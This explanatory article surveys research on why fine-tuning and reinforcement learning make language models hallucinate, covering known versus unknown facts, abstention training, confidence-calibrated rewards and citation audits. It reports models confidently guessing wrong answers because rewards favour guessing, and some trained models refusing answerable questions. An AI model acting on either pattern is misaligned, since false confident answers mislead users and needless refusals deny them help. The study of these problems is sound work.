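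Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. The constants b and c were about equal, so fitting an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as fitting a known one raised it.

This experiment used one model and questions with short answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The table shows results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

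| Training method | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | None supplied | 96% |
| Only the attention layers change | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | Over 93% | 91% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the left-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set had no unknown facts, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

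Self-distillation prevented most of the damage. The researchers saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then continued training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities. Changing only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

The damage was smaller with realistic training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, although it had been higher partway through training. Self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and slightly improved instruction-following scores. Fine-tuning on varied instructions should therefore do less harm than training for many epochs on a list of new facts.

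### When a whole type of fact is new

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They first taught the model the facts for 2,000 of these people, then used half of that group for fine-tuning and half for testing. The model did not see the other 1,000 people until fine-tuning.

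Accuracy on known facts of one type, such as subject of study, fell by more than half when every fine-tuning example of that type was unknown to the model. Accuracy on other types and on real facts from Wikidata also fell, though by less. The drop was much smaller if the training set kept some known facts of the affected type. Without them, even a few unknown facts severely reduced accuracy.

Dang and colleagues conclude that whether a type of fact is wholly unfamiliar matters more than the overall share of unknown facts. Removing the known examples also gave the model much less practice at that kind of question, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. Less practice doesn't explain the damage to real facts as easily.

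These results also suggest that stopping training before a model has learned the new facts may not be enough to prevent hallucination if a whole type of fact is unknown. Most of the experiments used only three epochs, which is an ordinary length of training and probably too short for the model to learn most of the unknown facts.

The order of the training examples also mattered. A model trained on unknown facts, with known facts equal to 20% of the training data added at the end, was almost as accurate on the invented people as a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. Most of the experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the main results also held in models with up to 32 billion.

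### Guessing or interference?

One explanation is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches the model to guess. Suppose a training example asks where an obscure person was born and gives the answer "Leeds". A model with no information about the person can't connect the name to the answer, but it can learn to answer such questions by confidently naming a place. It may then do the same for other people it has no information about.

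Kaplan and colleagues doubt that a habit of answering explains the loss of known facts. If it were the only cause, the names in the new facts shouldn't matter. To test this, they taught a model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

With 1 million new facts, realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, whereas random codes reduced it by no more than 4. The model learned both sets completely. In a separate comparison with 10,000 facts, replacing more of each realistic name with random characters steadily reduced the damage:

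| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

The researchers measured similarity before fine-tuning, so it can't be a result of the new training. They explain the pattern as interference between facts that the model stores in similar ways. In simplified form, the effect of learning one new fact is:

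change in the score of an answer to an old question ≈ learning rate × effect on that answer × similarity of the two names

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. Training a model on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score it gives "Greece" for similar names, including Milan. If this happens often enough, "Greece" can overtake "Italy" as the answer for Milan. A random code resembles "Milan" less, so learning its country has little effect on the scores for Milan.

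Dang and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy also spreads to questions with similar wording. When they used one kind of question to train a model on facts it did not know, its accuracy on that kind fell by 25.6 points. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording. After this training, the model also paid less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the rest of it.

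Interference is the better explanation for these results, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model could previously answer, and such a habit would be easier to see on questions whose answers the model never knew.

### The unfamiliar-examples experiment

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2025, first released in 2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues kept the fine-tuning questions the same and changed only the answers. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, and the questions came from the TriviaQA dataset. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by drawing 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones.

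They compared three versions of the training set:

- Every question had its true answer.
- Familiar questions had their true answers, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know".
- The same number of questions had "I don't know", but the researchers chose them at random.

All three models answered most familiar test questions correctly when they attempted them. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained to decline unfamiliar questions said "I don't know" more often. The third model declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Training therefore teaches a model when to decline only if it pairs "I don't know" with unfamiliar questions rather than random ones.

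In a multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the fine-tuned model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. The predictions of a model trained with answers spread evenly over the four letters for all questions moved towards an even split among all four.

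This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can determine how a model guesses. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reward-based tuning and with a second model, Mistral 7B. They caution that their explanation applies best to wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are about things a model partly knows.

### Tuning a small model on a larger model's answers

Many small models learn from text written by a larger model. The larger model usually knows more, so its answers may include facts that the small one does not know. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether training on such answers makes the small model hallucinate more.

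The researchers had two old models, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, answer the TriviaQA training questions. They built a training set from each model's answers, keeping the right ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model separately on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions after each of five epochs.

| Average over five epochs | Trained on 7B's answers | Trained on 13B's answers |
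|---|---|---|
| Right | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| Wrong | 704 | 1,491 |
| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 9% | 16% |

Wee and Baghdadi found that fine-tuning on the larger model's answers increased the number of wrong answers by an average of 125%. The five increases in that average ranged from 44% to 234%, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

The small model also gave more right answers. It attempted about 1,574 more questions on average, and its right and wrong answers each rose by 787. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, this change would raise the score if the penalty per wrong answer were below 1 point, reduce it if the penalty were above 1 point, and leave it unchanged at exactly 1 point.

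The experiment can't separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of having fewer "I don't know" examples. The 13B model knew more answers, so its training set contained fewer of these examples, which could by itself make the small model less cautious. Adding Kang and colleagues' control, which attaches "I don't know" to the same number of questions at random, would help to separate the two. The training sets also contained only answers the researchers had checked, whereas text from a larger model normally includes some of its mistakes.

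Training a small model on a larger model's output can also reduce hallucination. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), small models learned from a larger model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, instead of from a single correct token each time. They hallucinated less than models with ordinary fine-tuning in most comparisons. Some of those tests measured faithfulness in summaries, so they don't contradict Wee and Baghdadi's result on trivia. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that, on questions that require knowledge, a small model can pick up the larger model's overconfidence and hallucinate as a result.

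### Training a model to decline

Kang and colleagues' second training set is an example of abstention fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers for unknown facts with "I don't know". After this change, training for longer stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

A fair test has to include both questions that the original model answered correctly and questions that it got wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides its test questions this way. The fine-tuned model should keep answering the first group and decline the second. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that models can fail by declining too often or by continuing to hallucinate.

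Longer responses create a further difficulty, because a model may know some of the facts in an answer and not others. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, addressed this by removing only the unknown facts from the training responses. Their Recall Rewrite method works in four steps:

1. A second model splits each training response into individual claims.
2. It writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
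3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a matching answer and no more than two produce a contradictory one.
4. The second model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

For Qwen 3 4B, about 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge counted as known. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,468 conversations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The table also includes the chat version that Alibaba released and UNIT-cut, an earlier method that removes claims that the base model gives a low probability. The false-claim counts are calculated from the published numbers and percentages of supported claims. A claim counts as false if the person's Wikipedia page didn't support it, so some of these claims may be true.

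| Version of Qwen 3 4B | Refusals | True claims | False claims, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |
| Alibaba's chat version | 243 | 6,100 | 4,000 |

UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Recall Rewrite removed far more false claims but also lost half of the true ones, mainly because it refused half of the requests. Most of these refusals seem justified, since the ordinary version had hallucinated about the same people. But on another test, Recall Rewrite sometimes refused to write about well-known subjects.

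Alibaba's version refused nearly as often as Recall Rewrite but made more than twice as many true claims. A small model can therefore refuse often without losing as much useful content as Recall Rewrite did. The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, because Alibaba's version went through much more training.

Becker and colleagues also tested FLAME, which trains the model on its own responses. FLAME did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, because a model's own responses can contain hallucinations as well as facts it knows.

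### A company with 1,000 question-answer pairs

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its staff and has 1,000 question-answer pairs. The base model already knows the answers to 600, which concern tax rules, common software and the company's public products. The other 400 concern internal matters, such as who approves travel expenses.

The company can sort the pairs with Gekhman and colleagues' method, which asks the base model each question with ten different sets of solved examples. It should rewrite yes-or-no questions to require a specific answer. Otherwise, a model that always says "yes" will appear to know the answers to roughly half of them.

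The company should then set aside some pairs for testing, for example 100 known and 50 unknown. The known pairs test whether fine-tuning has damaged existing knowledge, and the unknown pairs test whether the model declines to answer or guesses. This leaves 500 known pairs for training and several options for the remaining unknown pairs.

| What the company does with the unknown facts | Likely result | Main risk |
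|---|---|---|
| Supplies them as documents with each request | The model can answer when the right document is in the prompt | The search finds the wrong document |
| Trains the model to reply "I don't know" | The model declines these questions and similar ones | It also declines questions it could answer |
| Trains on the true answers and stops early | The model learns the format but few of the new facts | Most internal questions remain unanswerable |
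| Trains on the true answers until the model learns them | The model can answer from memory | It loses some old facts, and the new ones go out of date |

Supplying documents is the best default, because the company can change a document whenever a policy changes. The company can still fine-tune on the 500 known pairs to teach answer style. Documents may also help the model to decline. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked models about recent features of the video game Minecraft that the searchable documents did not cover. A single search significantly increased correct abstention compared with no search in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. However, prompting models to answer only from the supplied text made them decline many answerable questions.

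Whether to add abstention training depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. In an invented example, the model originally answers 95 of the 100 known test questions correctly and gets the other five and all 50 unknown ones wrong. After abstention training, it answers 80 correctly, gets seven wrong across both groups and declines the rest. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the score changes from 95 − 55L to 80 − 7L. The training is worthwhile if L is above about 0.3.

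Early stopping is a poor way to teach the 400 facts because it limits the damage mainly by ending training before the model has learned them. If the assistant has to work without documents, self-distillation is better. The company should keep known examples of each type in the training set and could put some of them at the end, as Dang and colleagues did. Facts about projects with ordinary names may do more damage than facts about projects with random codes.

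The company also has to repeat the sorting if it changes the base model. A newer model may know some of the 400 answers, and training it to say "I don't know" to those questions would teach it to withhold answers it knows. A smaller model may not know all of the original 600, so the old training set could teach it to guess.

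## Reinforcement learning that rewards guessing or declining

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated more than the older o1 on questions about people. OpenAI trained all three with large-scale reinforcement learning, so if guessing earns a higher reward than declining, the models should learn to guess.

The figures come from a system card, a document in which a developer reports its own safety tests. PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions on publicly available facts about people.

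| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. It explains o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. OpenAI adds that more research is needed to find the cause.

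The numbers fit this explanation. The two rates don't add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all questions, not just the ones a model attempted. If so, o1 left 37 of every 100 PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left eight. o3 therefore answered 29 more, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. On SimpleQA the ratio was worse, with two more right answers and seven more wrong ones per 100 questions, though OpenAI calls the effect there minor.

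These results can't show that reinforcement learning caused the increase, since o1 was also trained with it and the models differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't published. Newer reasoning models don't always guess more, either. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Testing this properly requires training the same model with different rewards.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

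Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 problems from mathematics competitions. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so the models gained nothing by declining.

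The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions, some of which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary problems, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, one number is erased from a list of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the rest have an average of 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. The altered version doesn't say that the list starts at 1, so 37 is also possible, because the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 have the same average. A model with ordinary training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

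After training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. The models already rarely declined before training, with average refusal rates of at most about 20%.

Next, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the two kinds of training. AMC 23 is a set of 40 solvable competition problems.

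| Model | UMWP refusals, ordinary training | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | AMC 23 accuracy, ordinary training | AMC 23 accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

The three larger models now declined far more often than they had before any of this training. The smallest barely changed when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, but at 30% its average refusal rate reached about 90%. On AMC 23 the models lost 3 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. Losses on the other solvable problems were at most 5 points, and three of the four models lost nothing on MATH-500, a standard problem set. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more, and at 50%, Llama's average on solvable problems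 fell from 36% to 25%.

This is good evidence that the reward matters, since the models, the training method and most of the problems stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, as Shi and colleagues claim. They point to SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on these rose from 1% to 94%, although its unanswerable training problems were all mathematical. But the answerable questions in the study were all mathematical too, so it didn't test whether the model had started to decline almost every factual question, which would produce the same high score on SelfAware.

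The training data also contained mistakes. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that only 87% were correct. In some of the others, training may have rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

### An answer with a 40% chance of being right

Adding unanswerable problems works only if the developer knows which problems have no answer. Ordinary factual questions have answers, but the model may not know them. Two other methods handle this case by changing the reward.

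Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions: +1, −1 and 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence with each answer. Their method, RLCR, uses this formula:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality.

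Suppose a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 40%, its reward is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, when it is right and −0.4², or −0.16, when it is wrong. The average is 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.16. If it states a confidence of 100%, its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.2. The table compares the average rewards.

| Reward | Answering | "I don't know" | Favoured behaviour |
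|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.4 | 0 | Guess |
| 1 if right, −1 otherwise | −0.2 | −1 | Guess |
| TruthRL | −0.2 | 0 | Abstain |
| RLCR | 0.16 if it states 40%, −0.2 if it states 100% | 0 at best | Answer and state 40% |

Penalising wrong answers does not discourage guessing if abstaining is penalised equally, as in the second row. With TruthRL, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold that Kalai and colleagues' rule gives for a 1-point penalty. RLCR has no such threshold and favours giving the most likely answer at any level of confidence, provided the model reports that confidence accurately.

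Damani and colleagues prove this in general. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence is p. Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Rewarding accurate confidence alone would not work, because a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state a confidence of 0% and get a perfect Brier score. A model that honestly stated 40% confidence in its best answer would lose 0.24 points on average. The reward for a right answer removes this incentive. It would not always do so if the formula used the logarithmic score, another common measure, which has no upper limit on its penalty. The honest answer at 40% would then earn −0.27 on average, even with the reward for being right, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn 0.

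### What TruthRL gains and loses

During TruthRL training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and both earn −1, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If abstentions earn 0 while wrong answers earn −1, the abstentions are above average and become more common. When a group contains more right answers than wrong ones, its average is above 0, so abstentions become less common.

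Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The right-or-wrong reward in this experiment was +1 or −1. The table gives averages over the four sets, as shares of all questions.

| Model and setting | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL |
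|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 53.1% wrong, 32.1% right | 63.3% wrong, 36.7% right | 20.5% wrong, 31.0% right |
| Llama, documents | 54.1% wrong, 37.7% right | 47.7% wrong, 52.2% right | 18.8% wrong, 44.4% right |
| Qwen, no documents | 61.4% wrong, 22.7% right | 70.6% wrong, 28.6% right | 12.9% wrong, 18.6% right |
| Qwen, documents | 46.5% wrong, 38.6% right | 50.1% wrong, 47.9% right | 14.6% wrong, 37.6% right |

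The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic, but it did not always increase hallucination. When given documents, Llama gave fewer wrong answers after this training because it got much better at finding the right ones. Hallucination increased most without documents, when the model had to rely on memory.

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL reduced accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points and the rate of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. It avoided between three and eight wrong answers for every right answer lost.

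Llama trained with TruthRL also seems to abstain mostly when it should. On difficult CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and hallucinated on 15.5%. Llama trained with the right-or-wrong reward hallucinated on nearly all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, the TruthRL version abstained on only 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training. A version fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" to questions it could not answer declined 91.3% of the same problems.

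A developer can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering pays when 2p − 1 is greater than a, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, with documents. (The accuracy column is calculated from the other published figures.)

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
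|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 50.5% |

The results moved in the predicted direction. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge this by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score that a reward of 0 trains for. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on the use, just as the right penalty does in a test.

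A more elaborate version of TruthRL did no better than the simple one. Before training, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. During training, the model earned a full point for abstaining on unknown questions. When the model was given documents, its average hallucination rate was 18.9%, compared with 18.8% for the simple version. The researchers attribute this result to the labels going out of date as the model improves during training.

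### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR by training the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B. Their main training set was a modified HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without enough information.

To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The last two columns of the table cover six other tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

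| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The model trained on whether its answers were right or wrong was correct 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points. These figures add up to 100, as they would if the model had reported 100% confidence in every answer. The two figures also add up to almost exactly 100 on the other tests. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 in both cases.

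Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Calibration error did rise from 40 to 46 points on six tests, but on a seventh, HotpotQA, it fell from 53 to 37 points because accuracy went up while the model remained overconfident.

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. With training on mathematics instead, accuracy was almost the same with either reward (72.7% and 72.9%), and RLCR reduced calibration error from 26 points to 10.

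The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. The model rewarded only for correct answers still had an error of 34 points on HotpotQA when given the same instructions to analyse its confidence. The RLCR model had an error of 9 points even without the written analysis. The analysis raised the average length of a HotpotQA response from 113 tokens to 249.

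RLCR is less reliable on unfamiliar questions, where its calibration error is still large at 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. Extra fine-tuning before RLCR on mathematics improved calibration further, but reduced accuracy on tests outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%.

RLCR also doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers, and 38% of its answers on HotpotQA were still wrong. Its benefit depends on how the confidence figure is used. With the same model, a program could hide answers below 80% confidence in a medical application and below 30% in a quiz. With TruthRL, the developer has to choose the threshold before training. If nobody uses the confidence figure, TruthRL is the safer choice, because RLCR still gives answers in which it has little confidence. The published results can't show which method abstains more accurately,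 because the two studies used different versions of their models and of HotpotQA.

### Rewards based on human preferences

Chatbots also learn from rewards based on what people prefer, which can make their token probabilities a less accurate measure of confidence. Pretraining favours a model that gives an answer a probability of 80% if it is right 80% of the time. A reward for the whole answer favours giving the best answer every time. If the model learns to do this, its probability for that answer approaches 100%, although the answer is still right only 80% of the time. This may partly explain why GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

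Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, including training on human preferences. In a 2023 study they cite, the confidence that such models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Preference training may therefore leave a model with some useful information about its uncertainty that its token probabilities no longer reflect. Other studies they cite, however, found that models are also overconfident when they state their confidence in words.

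Preference training less clearly increases hallucination. Wei and colleagues included a version of it in their comparison, with mixed results. Without documents, Llama's hallucination rate fell from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG but rose on the other three sets, and its average accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. With documents, its average hallucination rate fell from 54.1% to 49.6% and its accuracy rose. Qwen's average hallucination rate changed by about 1 point, with or without documents.

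Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to guess or decline probably depends on what the people comparing its answers prefer. If they choose a detailed false answer over "I don't know" because they don't check it, the reward will favour the false answer. If they check the facts and mark down errors, the same method could teach the model to decline.

### What developers report in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's current flagship model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning.

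OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, because it chose cases prone to hallucination. This selection also makes the comparison between models harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers a question falsely half the time, and the question enters the test only after the model gets it wrong. On a second run, the same model would be right half the time and would seem to have improved. Some of Astra's advantage could come from this effect if the test includes errors made by Sol.

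Another test gave the models a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was not working. A response failed if it didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This test is closer to the experiments on abstention, since the right response is to admit that something is missing. OpenAI ran it without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such failures, so the failure rates in those products may be lower.

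OpenAI says its work on Astra's alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) included changes to both the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning. Astra is also a more capable model in general, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the reward contributed, even if OpenAI now rewards abstention in the way Wei and colleagues suggest.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. These figures are comparable with o3's 33% on PersonQA only if the questions and scoring were the same. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Both claims of improvement come from the companies that make the models.

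Outside tests don't always show the same progress. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience. The model was still guessing on most of the questions it could not answer correctly, a year after OpenAI had reported the problem in o3.

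## Differences between developers, and between open and closed models

Who made a model and whether its parameters are available to download are weak guides to how often it hallucinates, although some studies find a gap between open and closed models. Most people can find out these two facts, but not how the model was trained or what the developer rewarded in training.

### An audit of 69,557 citations

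Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web search, and most were the smaller or cheaper products of their developers. (The paper counts seven developers but names six.) A program looked up each of the 69,557 citations in three databases, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and gave the best match a score out of 100:

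score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. In the main results, any citation that scores below 80 counts as a hallucination, so a citation with the right authors and year passes if at least two-thirds of its title matches. In a lenient version, scores of 65 or more pass.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Hallucination rate | Lenient rate |
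|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | Open | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral (France) | Open | 48.3% | 18.1% |
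| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta (US) | Open | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lenient rates are probably closer to the share of citations to papers that don't exist. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 225 of the citations. It found all 75 that had scored 80 or more, 71 of the 75 that had scored between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 that had scored below 65. The middle group makes up 58% of the citations counted as hallucinated in the main results. Counting that group as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

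Only about 6% of the failed citations, or 2.5% of all citations, were complete inventions that resembled no publication in the databases. More often, a model had garbled the details of a real paper.

### Developer, openness and country

The rates for OpenAI's three models range from 11.4% to 45.3%, which covers most of the spread among all ten models. A developer's newer model doesn't always have a lower rate. OpenAI's rate fell by 34 percentage points between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose by 8 points between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. Both changes are smaller on the lenient measure but go in the same directions.

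A model can also be poor at one task and good at another. Haiku 4.5 did worst of the ten models on citations, but it had the lowest rate of invented software packages (3.6%) among the five models that Churilov tested.

The next table compares groups of models in the audit. The first column of rates is Naser's, and the other two are calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Weighted by citations | Each model counted equally | Lenient, weighted by citations |
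|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight (5 models) | 41.3% | 41.5% | 16.9% |
| Closed (5) | 42.3% | 37.1% | 18.0% |
| US (7) | 42.1% | 38.4% | 16.9% |
| Chinese (2) | 37.0% | 38.0% | 18.4% |
| European (1) | 48.3% | 48.3% | 18.1% |

Open models do better than closed ones by 1 point if every citation counts equally. If every model counts equally, closed models do better by 4 points, because the two GPT-5 models, which have low rates but named few papers, then count as much as the others. The difference is no basis for choosing a model, since its direction depends on the weighting. Naser also calls the difference negligible.

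The comparison by country is weaker still. The two Chinese models are 18 points apart, so dropping either one would change the Chinese average by about 9 points. The European figure is the rate for one Mistral model. On the lenient measure, the Chinese models do slightly worse than the American ones instead of better. Naser reports that the difference between the US and China is statistically significant, but the test treats tens of thousands of citations as independent evidence. Comparing countries requires many developers from each, and this comparison includes only three American developers, two Chinese and one European.

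### Recent papers and seminal papers

The request affected the failure rate much more than the country did. When Naser asked for the significant advances of 2020 to 2025, 74.1% of the citations failed the check. When the request was for the most important and influential papers, which the study calls the "seminal" framing, 55.0% failed. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

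Naser suggests that older, famous papers appear in many training documents and recent ones in few, which fits what Kalai and colleagues predict about rare facts. The results by subject also fit: the rate was 26.6% for AI, which is widely discussed online, and 50.1% for structural engineering. But the two requests also differed in their general wording, so the dates may not explain the whole gap.

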